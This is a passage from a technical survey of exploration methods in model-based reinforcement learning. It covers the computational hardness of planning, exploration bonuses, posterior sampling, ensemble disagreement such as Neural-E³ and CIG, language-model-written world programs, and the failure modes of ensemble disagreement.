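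Dann and colleagues also give an algorithm, VALOR, that avoids the joint search when actions have fixed effects on the hidden state. Without listing the surviving value functions, VALOR checks whether they agree about a state by solving two linear programs, which find the highest and lowest values that any of them assigns to it. If the two values are close, it stops exploring from that state. The number of solver calls is polynomial, but the bound on episodes grows as M³H⁸K/ε⁵, where M is the largest number of hidden states at any step and K is the number of actions. With M = H = 10, K = 4 and ε = 0.1, that is 4 × 10¹⁶ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

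Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, study agents that can query a simulator in any state. Every policy in a given set has a value function that is linear in d known features, and the agent has to do nearly as well as the best policy in the set. They prove that this is NP-hard when each policy in the set takes the highest-scoring action, and that the running time must be nearly exponential in d^(1/3) when the policies choose actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. The second result depends on the randomized exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm, even a randomized one, can solve the logic problem 3-SAT with n variables in time less than exponential in n.

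That hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a deterministic algorithm that takes less than exponential time, and a day later Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another, with a computer-checked proof. A deterministic algorithm also refutes the randomized version of the hypothesis, because a randomized algorithm can ignore its random numbers. Karimi and Tan's exponential bound still follows from the hypothesis, but because the hypothesis is false, the bound no longer establishes anything about running time. They also state that both of their problems are NP-hard, which doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

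| Problem | Assumption | Support after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in a known factored process | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| OLIVE's search (Dann and colleagues) | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| Highest-scoring policies, polynomial time (Karimi and Tan) | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| Randomized policies, exponential time (Karimi and Tan) | Randomized exponential time hypothesis | Lost |
| Low-rank exploration with one-context regression (Rohatgi and Foster) | Cryptographic | Unchanged |

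NP-hardness alone doesn't rule out algorithms that are slower than polynomial but faster than exponential, and the refutation of ETH makes these more plausible. It doesn't help anyone plan today, though. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the faster of OpenAI's two versions of the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

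### Searching less often

An agent can reduce its total computation by planning only when its data have changed enough to matter. *Sample and Computationally Efficient Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to environments that evolve in continuous time. Its basic algorithm picks the best combination of policy and surviving model after every measurement. A variant updates the policy on the order of d log N times, where d is the eluder dimension of the model class and N is the number of measurements. With 10,000 measurements and a dimension of 10, that is about 90 updates instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. Each update still requires constrained planning, which is no easier than before.

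### One fitted model and a bonus

An agent can avoid searching for the most favourable surviving model by keeping a single model and adding an artificial reward, called an exploration bonus, wherever it has little data. The bonus makes unfamiliar places look attractive, as optimism does.

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, Opt-AC, works as follows:

1. It fits one model to all the data by maximum likelihood. An approximate fit is enough.
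2. It computes the bonus for each state and action.
3. It starts from the last step and works backwards. At each step, it evaluates the policy it has already fixed for the later steps, including the bonuses, and picks the action with the highest value.
4. It runs the new policy in H − 1 real episodes, taking two consecutive random actions at a different point in each, and returns to step 1.

The fitted model supplies a list of d features φ(s, a) for every state and action, and the bonus is

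3H · min{ α √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), 1 }, where Λ = λI + the sum of φφᵀ over past data.

If the features only identify the state and action, the square root is 1/√(λ + n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. With richer features, trying an action in one state also counts toward similar states.

Step 3 still produces a plan, but it uses only policy evaluation. No regression target contains a maximum, and the agent simulates the states that the policy would visit, so errors add up over the steps instead of multiplying. This takes more regressions, 45 per round for a ten-step problem, because the agent re-evaluates all the later steps each time it moves back by one. With four actions, ε = 0.1 and perfect coverage, each regression may have an error of up to about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Doubling the horizon to 20 steps makes this allowed error 16 times smaller, while the error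 allowed in ordinary planning becomes about a trillion times smaller.

Opt-AC's bound on real episodes is about H⁵d³A²/ε², ignoring logarithms. For H = 5 steps, A = 4 actions, d = 3 and ε = 0.1, the leading term is 135 million, compared with 720 million for DREEM. However, Opt-AC requires every candidate model to be low-rank, while DREEM requires this only of the real environment. Opt-AC also requires the reward to be known during exploration.

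The agent must also be able to start simulations from a distribution that covers the states the best policy would reach in each fitted model. When it starts from uniformly random states of the lock with thirty lamps, the coverage constant C is 2 if the lamps flicker at random. If every lamp always stays off, C is about two billion, because almost none of the random starting states ever occur. The error allowed in each regression shrinks with the square of C.

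A bonus also uses less prior knowledge than elimination does. On the ten-step lock, elimination settles a digit with one press. Over a thousand rounds, with the formula's unspecified constants set to 1, the bonus for a press would stay at its maximum until the agent had tried that press about 40 times.

Huang and colleagues tested a practical variant on simulated control tasks, with four runs per method. It improved the policy with the update rule of soft actor-critic, a standard model-free method, instead of working backwards as in step 3. On HalfCheetah, a running task, soft actor-critic scored 4,994, the variant without a bonus 6,152, and the variant with a bonus 6,454. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the bonus lowered the variant's score from 2,701 to 1,910, below soft actor-critic's 2,081. The paper's text nevertheless lists Ant among the tasks where the bonus helps. Scores on Ant varied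 by several hundred points between runs, so these experiments are weak evidence about the bonus's effect.

### Reweighting models instead of discarding them

Posterior sampling needs no elimination threshold, because the agent weights the candidates by how well they fit the data and plans with one drawn at random. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling*, add a preference for models that promise more reward. After t episodes, the weight of model M is proportional to

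p₀(M) · exp( γ · t · V_M + the fit of M to the data ),

if all episodes start in the same state. Here p₀ is the starting weight, V_M is the value of the best policy under M, and γ sets the strength of the optimism. The fit adds up the log-probabilities of the observed transitions and subtracts the squared errors of the predicted rewards, each with its own scaling factor.

In the earlier example, a button works with probability 0.8 and a candidate model puts that probability at 0.9. The likelihood test keeps the candidate for about 225 presses without discounting it, then eliminates it permanently. A sampling agent that uses unscaled log-probabilities and no optimism reduces the candidate's weight gradually, to about 1/80 of the true model's after 100 presses and about 1/20,000 after 225. The weight never reaches zero unless the candidate assigned zero probability to something that happened.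 If unlucky data lowers the true model's weight, later data can raise it again.

The optimism term has the opposite effect. With γ = 0.05, a model that predicts 0.5 more reward per episode than another gains 0.025 nats on it every episode. It keeps its lead until the data lower its relative weight faster than that. When the agent draws such a model, the resulting policy either earns the predicted reward or visits states where the model is wrong, which lowers the model's weight.

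Agarwal and Zhang bound the number of episodes for many classes of problem, including those with a small witness rank. They still assume that the true model is in the model class and that the agent can plan exactly for any one model. This is ordinary planning, without a joint search over models and policies, but it remains NP-hard for factored processes.

The agent also has to draw a model according to the weights, but with 256^1000 candidates it can't compute all the weights. Agarwal and Zhang suggest approximating the draw with an ensemble of models or with Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly adjusts one model's parameters by following the gradient of its score and adding random noise. The score includes V_M, the value of the best policy under that model, so an exact version of this sampler would have to solve a planning problem at every step. Dropping the optimism term avoids this planning,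 but Agarwal and Zhang added the term to obtain worst-case guarantees.

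## Replacing the full set with a few learned models

When a model class is too large to search, an agent can use a few learned models instead. Henaff's Neural-E³, a practical version of the disagreement method, keeps four to eight neural networks, retrains them all on everything the agent has seen, and explores where their predictions differ. It can handle images and continuous states, but the proof no longer covers it, because nothing ensures that any of the networks is close to the true environment.

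### How Neural-E³ works

1. The agent creates several networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Each network takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, or a distribution over next states.
2. The agent searches the networks' predictions for actions on which they disagree, and takes those actions in the real environment.
3. It adds the new transitions to its stored data and trains every network on random batches from the store, with different batches for each network. Training raises the probability that a network gives to the next states that really occurred.
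4. After a fixed number of rounds, it stops exploring and computes a policy that earns reward.

When actions have fixed effects, the search in step 2 builds a tree of action sequences. Each point in the tree holds one predicted state per network. Each network continues from its own earlier prediction, so a small difference can grow along the sequence. The score of an action is the largest squared distance between any two networks' predictions. The agent next extends the point whose average predicted state is farthest from its nearest neighbour in the tree. On the ten-step lock, most sequences end in the same dead state, so the search would stop extending them after the first few. When the tree reaches its size limit, which was 2,000 points in Henaff's experiments, the agent picks the sequence with the most disagreement per step.

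In a noisy environment, the best next action depends on what has just happened, so the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of planning a fixed sequence. The search simulates many runs and spends more of them on branches that have scored well. Each point in the search tree holds 100 sampled states per network, and the score is the largest distance between two networks' samples. The agent takes only the first action of the best sequence and then searches again.

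In step 4, the agent can use the same search with average predicted reward as the score. Henaff found this impractical when rewards are rare, even with a perfect model, and misleading rewards could steer the search away from the best actions. For these tasks, the agent trains a deep Q-network (DQN) on the transitions it collected while exploring, without running new episodes. A DQN is a neural network that learns the value of each action directly. The final policy does not use the networks that predict states, which only guide data collection.

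### What the small set loses

Neural-E³, the practical version of Henaff's algorithm, never discards a model. One reviewer objected that the elimination stage seemed to be missing, which made it unclear how the theory could guide practice. Henaff answers in the published paper that both versions keep models with low error on the data. The exact version eliminates the other models, while the practical version trains its networks to avoid predictions that fit the data badly.

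This answer works for the data already collected. If a network has the third digit of the lock wrong, training corrects the digit, and the corrected network is in effect a new candidate that fits. Retraining also has an advantage over a fixed list of candidates. In the lock with the jammed third position, the exact agent ran out of candidates, but flexible networks could learn after a few failures that every press there kills the lock.

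The exact algorithm keeps every model that fits the data, so if they all make the same prediction about a policy, the true model does too. Five networks may agree by coincidence about places the agent has not visited. If the agent knows nine digits of the lock and each network independently guesses between two possible values for the tenth, all five make the same guess one time in sixteen, and half of those guesses are wrong. Four networks all agree one time in eight, and eight networks one time in 128. Real networks share a design and a set of data, so they can make the same mistake much more often. Henaff reports that different starting weights and batches made the networks diverse enough in the experiments, and suggests as future work training them to disagree about unfamiliar inputs.

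This version also drops the stopping rule, because Henaff found it simpler to fix the number of exploration rounds than to tune the disagreement threshold for each task. On the noisy lock, the agent explored for 125 episodes with five levels, 500 with ten and 1,500 with twenty. Henaff picked these numbers after considering three settings for each lock length. An agent in a new environment would have no such guide, and fixing the number of rounds gives no sign of whether anything is left to learn.

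### The 2019 experiments

In Henaff's noisy lock, two of the three states at each level are good and the third is dead. In each good state, two of the four buttons lead to the good states of the next level and the other two to the dead state. One time in ten, the two good destinations swap. At the last level, one of the buttons gives a reward of 5.

Henaff used five networks to explore this lock and compared the result with three standard methods over five random seeds: a DQN, PPO, and PPO with random network distillation (RND). PPO improves a policy directly in small steps, and RND adds a bonus for observations that a network predicts badly. Neural-E³ reached the best possible reward on most seeds at every length. PPO alone never found the reward on the longer locks, and PPO with RND found it only after many more episodes.

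The DQN also did well on this version, though it often needed more episodes than Neural-E³. This surprised Henaff, because the DQN worked best with almost no random actions. Its starting weights may have happened to overestimate the value of untried actions, which would have led it to try them. Another published implementation of the same algorithm did very poorly.

The methods differ more clearly in the version that gives small, misleading rewards for entering the dead state. On the longer locks, only Neural-E³ found the large reward at the end, while the others settled for the small rewards in the dead state. Neural-E³ collected less reward than the others during exploration because it ignored these small rewards.

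The mazes used images as states, with a new maze in every episode, so the networks had to learn rules that hold across mazes. The reward was 2 for reaching the goal, −0.5 for hitting a wall, and −0.2 for any other step. Neural-E³ used four networks and explored for only 50 episodes. Henaff ran three seeds and compared it with an agent that had the same networks and planner but explored at random. The two agents did about equally well in 5 × 5 mazes, but Neural-E³ did better than the random explorer in larger ones. It even collected more reward while exploring, although it was not seeking reward. Reaching the goal was rare in the data, so the networks' predictions differed there, which led the agent to explore it.

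In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and gets a reward only at the top. Over five seeds, Neural-E³ solved it in fewer than 300 episodes and a DQN took about 1,200, while the agent with the RND bonus began to earn reward only after 10,000. Neural-E³ had a smaller advantage over the DQN on Acrobot, where a jointed arm has to swing above a given height.

The meta-review of Henaff's paper judged these experiments strong enough to support the algorithm. They show that networks that disagree can lead an agent to rare rewards, but they do not test several claims that matter for the theory:

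- Only the mazes isolate the effect of disagreement. On the other tasks, Neural-E³ differs from its rivals in several ways at once.
- No experiment compares it with another method that explores by disagreement.
- No experiment compares retraining with discarding, or checks whether the networks were accurate in places the agent had not visited.
- The lock has four actions and the control tasks have three, so the experiments say little about the factor of A⁴ in the bound.

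### Other ways to use an ensemble

Other researchers used disagreement among networks at about the same time. Model-Based Active Exploration (MAX), by Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, scores an action by the variance of the networks' predictions, whereas Neural-E³ uses the two networks that differ most. MAX switches between networks at random as it simulates an episode, while Neural-E³ has each network simulate the whole episode separately. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta use disagreement about a single step as a reward for training an exploration policy. The design of Neural-E³ follows the theory more closely, but no experiment in Henaff's 2019 paper shows that it works better.

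The strongest recent evidence for exploring by disagreement comes from Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*. They start from Plan2Explore, which trains a policy inside a learned model to visit states where an ensemble disagrees. Plan2Explore scores each step separately, so a simulated run can collect the same reward again and again for one uncertain corridor. The new method, Conditional Information Gain (CIG), subtracts whatever the earlier steps would already have revealed:

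score of step t = ln( disagreement at t + noise floor − overlap with earlier steps ).

Suppose the disagreement is 4 at each of two steps and the noise floor is 1. If the networks differ in unrelated ways at the two steps, the second step scores ln 5, or about 1.6. If they differ in exactly the same way, the overlap is 4²/(4 + 1) = 3.2, which leaves a disagreement of 0.8, and the score falls to ln 1.8, or about 0.6. The agent therefore prefers runs in which the networks disagree in different ways at different steps.

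Joseph and colleagues also found a limit on what a small ensemble can express. If an agent treats five networks as its only hypotheses, exploring only means finding out which of the five is right, which takes at most log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits. Identifying one of the lock's 1,024 codes takes ten bits. A single observation can provide all 2.3 bits, leaving no reward for the rest of the run. CIG avoids this by measuring how far apart the networks' predictions are instead of only identifying the right network. When Joseph and colleagues removed this correction, a simulated four-legged robot exploring a maze stalled early and never recovered.

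CIG had the best overall score in a comparison with six other methods on twelve tasks, with five seeds each and no external reward. In a grid world with seven rooms, it completed about ten times as many episodes as Plan2Explore. But on one obstructed maze, a method that simply seeks varied states succeeded about twice as often as CIG, and Plan2Explore covered the easiest task sooner. All the methods used the same underlying world model, so the differences come from the exploration reward.

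*SOMBRL* (2025) combines exploration with an ordinary task. The agent plans with the average of its networks and adds their disagreement, multiplied by a weight, to the reward. With a weight of zero, the agent is purely greedy, and with a very large weight it only explores. SOMBRL has theoretical guarantees like those of other optimistic methods but doesn't search over policies and models together, as they do. Like Opt-AC, it uses a bonus in place of a version space. Neither CIG nor SOMBRL gives the agent a list of models the data have ruled out.

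### Candidates written as programs

A neural network needs many transitions to learn a rule such as "a wrong press kills the lock", but a program can express it in one line, and the agent can run the program to simulate what would happen. Finding the right program among all the possible ones used to be difficult. Language models help because they can write plausible programs from a few observations, or suggest how to repair one that failed.

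The system in *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to a version space. Its agent learns video games in which coloured squares follow unknown rules. Each candidate model is a complete program that specifies what every object does, what happens when two objects collide, and how the player wins or loses. The agent keeps twenty candidates, although a game with five objects has more than 10²⁰ possible programs.

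The agent reweights its candidates instead of testing them against a threshold. It replays its own actions in each program 20 times and counts how often the program produces what happened. If one program reproduces an event in 2 of 20 replays and another does so in all 20, the second program's weight grows tenfold relative to the first's. The agent then draws a new set of twenty in proportion to the weights, so poor programs tend to disappear and good ones tend to appear more than once. It then changes single rules at random. It always accepts a change that makes a program more plausible, and it accepts a change that halves a program's plausibility with probability one half. A lost program can therefore come back, unlike a model that DREEM has discarded.

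To choose an experiment, the agent considers collisions it could cause, such as pushing a blue square into an orange one. It scores each collision by the reward it may bring and by how much the twenty programs' predictions of the result differ. The agent solved all ten games within ten lives, while the median human player solved nine. A double DQN finished no levels in that time, and a language model acting alone finished at most one level in any game.

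These games suit the method unusually well because their designers wrote them in the same language as the candidate programs, so the true program is always among the candidates. The agent solved the ten games without any advice, so it did not need the language model, which turns written hints from other players into likely rules. With human advice, the median number of attempts the agent needed fell from 2.5 to 1.25.

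*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) replaces the program with plain language. One language model predicts what will happen next from a prompt that includes a set of written hypotheses about the environment. A second language model proposes a revised set. The agent compares how probable the recent observations are under the old and new sets. It always accepts a set that raises this probability, and it accepts one that lowers the log-probability by 2 with probability e⁻², about 14 percent. The agent keeps only one set at a time, so it can't explore by looking for disagreement between sets. Instead, a reinforcement learner earns reward for finding transitions that the current hypotheses predict badly.

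Levy and colleagues tried this with a small language model, Phi-3-mini, in a text game where water makes plants grow and plants feed animals. Without hypotheses, the correct result of watering a seed was never among the model's three most likely predictions. After learning, it was among them 74 percent of the time, averaged over eight random seeds. For feeding a small animal, the figure was 2 percent. When the researchers changed the wording of the game's messages, accuracy on all the growing tasks fell to zero. The written hypotheses often listed particular examples instead of general rules. Training the model's weights on the same data gave perfect predictions in the original game and kept some accuracy after the wording changed.

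### OPINE-World and one program under repair

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) uses a single program as its environment model and repairs it. Its agent plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, so it must work out the rules, the goal and which pixels form an object. A language model writes the program, which must exactly reproduce the selected features and rewards of every recorded transition. When a prediction fails, the agent stops its plan, collects a few related examples, and has the language model write a new version that passes all the recorded cases. The agent keeps written notes of rival explanations that are too vague to run as code.

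The agent uses two sources of experiments. If the program contains a route to reward, the agent follows it, and a failure reveals an error that matters for the goal. This is close to optimism. If there is no such route, the agent looks for effects it doesn't understand. It groups its past observations by type of object, action and context, and gives each group the score

1 − (count of the most common result) / (1 + number of observations).

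A group with one observation scores 0.5. Nine identical results lower the score to 0.1, but a five-to-four split keeps it at 0.5. The score is therefore high for both untested actions and inconsistent ones. Because the games are deterministic, an inconsistent result means that the agent has overlooked something, so it looks for a feature that would separate the two results.

On the 25 public games, this system raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 1.5 to 78.4 percent and that of GPT-5.5 from 0.5 to 84.3 percent. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number a human needs. The low starting scores exaggerate the gain, because a model's score depends heavily on the setup around it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled once the model could keep its earlier reasoning.

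A better test removes one part of the system and keeps the rest. Without the uncertainty scores, Claude's result fell from 78.4 to 58.2 percent, and it completed 12 games instead of 20. Courtis and colleagues examined nine games in which the two versions reached different levels. The full system saw 920 distinct effects and the reduced one 449, but both wrote programs that explained nearly everything they had seen. The reduced version also repeated its action sequences more than twice as often. Its main weakness was therefore failing to find the informative experiments. Random exploration did not make up the difference.

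The system also did well against WorldCoder, an earlier program-writing agent, on small grid puzzles where both received a description of the objects. In the first episode of a puzzle with a locked door, it took 1.06 times the minimum number of actions, compared with 2.45 for WorldCoder. Passing every recorded case does not show how objects the agent has not touched will behave. Courtis and colleagues also limit their claims to deterministic games.

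Other systems have since scored higher on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark's standard setup, and EconoTimes (2026) reports that it scored 99.9 percent with a setup adapted to its provider. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 percent. These scores come from different models and setups, so they can't show which way of choosing experiments is best.

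### Pools that drop and revive candidates

Some newer systems keep a pool of models and remove the weaker ones. In *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a language model proposes candidates, and the agent weights each by how well it explains the data and keeps only the top few. It then chooses the experiment with the highest value of information. Dropping models by rank is riskier than dropping them by a threshold, because the true model can be removed when enough others rank above it, even if the data don't contradict it. The language model can propose changes to earlier models, which gives a discarded idea some chance of returning.

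*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) allows retired candidates to return. Every fifth round, the language model may name up to two of them, and the system refits them to all the data. The system also instructs the language model to propose candidates that differ in basic form, not only in parameters, which guards against a pool of near-copies.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) keeps a pool of programs for environments with hidden states and repeatedly refines promising ones. It scores them on a fixed set of recorded episodes, so the agent doesn't choose experiments. *Memento 3* (2026) extends a single model, made up of a written rulebook and a program that carries it out, to several in parallel. It also describes an earlier system, WALL-E, which removes individual rules when predicted and observed episodes differ. The best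 example of exact information gain is the work of Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2024). *Schema* (2026) places it among methods that combine language hypotheses with experiment design. Levy and colleagues note that the method computes the gain of every possible experiment, which is feasible only when there are few.

| System | What it keeps | What happens when a prediction fails | How it chooses experiments |
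|---|---|---|---|
| DREEM (exact) | Every model that fits | It discards the model for good | Largest disagreement between two models |
| Neural-E³ | 4 to 8 networks | It retrains all of them | Largest disagreement between two networks |
| Colas and colleagues | 20 programs | The program loses weight and may drop out | Reward plus disagreement |
| Levy and colleagues | One set of written hypotheses | A revised set may replace it | Badly predicted transitions |
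| Courtis and colleagues | One program and written notes | A language model repairs the program | Routes to reward, and untested or inconsistent effects |
| *Model Discovery Agent* | The top few models | The model falls in rank and may drop out | Highest value of information |

### When the models agree and are wrong

Disagreement measures how much the models differ from each other, so it can be small where all of them are wrong. Khan and Šiljak measured this in *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), using a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Three networks predicted how features of the camera image would change. Their disagreement was a fair guide to the real error in the block's position one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56, but the correlation fell to 0.22 at fifteen steps, which is a problem for any agent that plans long sequences of actions.

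Khan and Šiljak then made the floor slippery. The prediction error grew to 2.79 times its usual size, but disagreement between the networks fell to 0.77 times its usual size. Changing the lighting, which has no effect on how the block moves, raised disagreement by 13 percent. The networks were ignoring how the block had moved in earlier images, since replacing those images with copies of the current one changed the prediction error by at most a few percent.

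The training data contained only one level of friction, so the networks could not learn the effects of changing it. Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble would not help, because no member represents the difference. This is what a missing true model looks like in practice. The experiment covers one task, and the three networks had only about 5 percent of the published model's training steps, although the published model ignored the motion too. The experiment also tests a trained model in a changed world rather than an agent that is still exploring, but an exploring agent with these networks would have had little reason to visit the slippery part of a floor.

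Comparing predictions with actual outcomes did reveal the change, as the one-step prediction error doubled. The exact algorithm makes this comparison every round when it measures misfit. An agent with an ensemble can do the same by recording its error on new transitions before it trains on them. Large errors where the networks agreed suggest that their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

Ensemble disagreement can also become unreliable in long simulated runs. *Biased Dreams* (2026) finds that simulated runs in recurrent world models, which predict a compressed internal state, drift towards regions where the ensemble agrees, even as they move away from reality. In tasks with frequent rewards, this may make predicted rewards too high. Khan and Šiljak did not see this drift in their own models, where disagreement kept growing over 50 steps but became a poor guide to which predictions were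 wrong. In either case, a gap between predicted and earned reward is a warning sign.

Using a language model to write the candidate models adds another way for them to agree on a mistake. In one of the games of Colas and colleagues, a player left the false advice that green blocks were dangerous. The agent given this advice avoided green blocks for its first three episodes, while other players touched them about five times. Candidates written by one language model may share such a mistake even without false advice, and then no disagreement between them will lead the agent to correct it.

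### When the agent chases noise

An agent can also spend its time on things that no amount of data will make predictable. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of an agent that never stops watching a television showing random images. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes it to confusing uncertainty that comes from a lack of data with uncertainty inherent in the environment.

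An agent that seeks prediction errors will keep watching a lamp that comes on at random half the time, because its best guess is wrong half the time however long it watches. An agent can instead seek disagreement within an ensemble of networks, each of which estimates the lamp's probability from its own samples. The estimates are typically off by 0.16 after 10 samples and by 0.016 after 1,000, so the disagreement fades and the agent moves on. Tests by Joseph and colleagues support this. When they added a random distraction to three grid-world tasks, only CIG and Plan2Explore, which both reward ensemble disagreement alone, still completed a useful number of episodes.

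This protection depends on what the agent measures. Many ensembles consist of networks that predict a whole distribution, and the total variance of their predictions includes the noise. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that using total variance does little harm when every state is equally noisy, since the differences between states still reflect missing knowledge. If some states are noisier than others, the agent seeks out the noisy ones even when it already models them well. Information gain avoids this by subtracting the expected noise.

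Estimating disagreement from samples can also reintroduce noise. If an agent samples 100 states from each of two perfect models of the lock with thirty flickering lamps, the two samples will almost never share a lamp pattern. If it compares whole states, it will estimate the distance as 2, the maximum, although the models are identical. Comparing the predicted probability of each lamp separately avoids this problem.

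A designer can spot an agent chasing noise by plotting the networks' disagreement in one place against the number of visits. If the agent keeps returning and the disagreement doesn't fall, the cause is probably noise or a detail that the networks can't learn.
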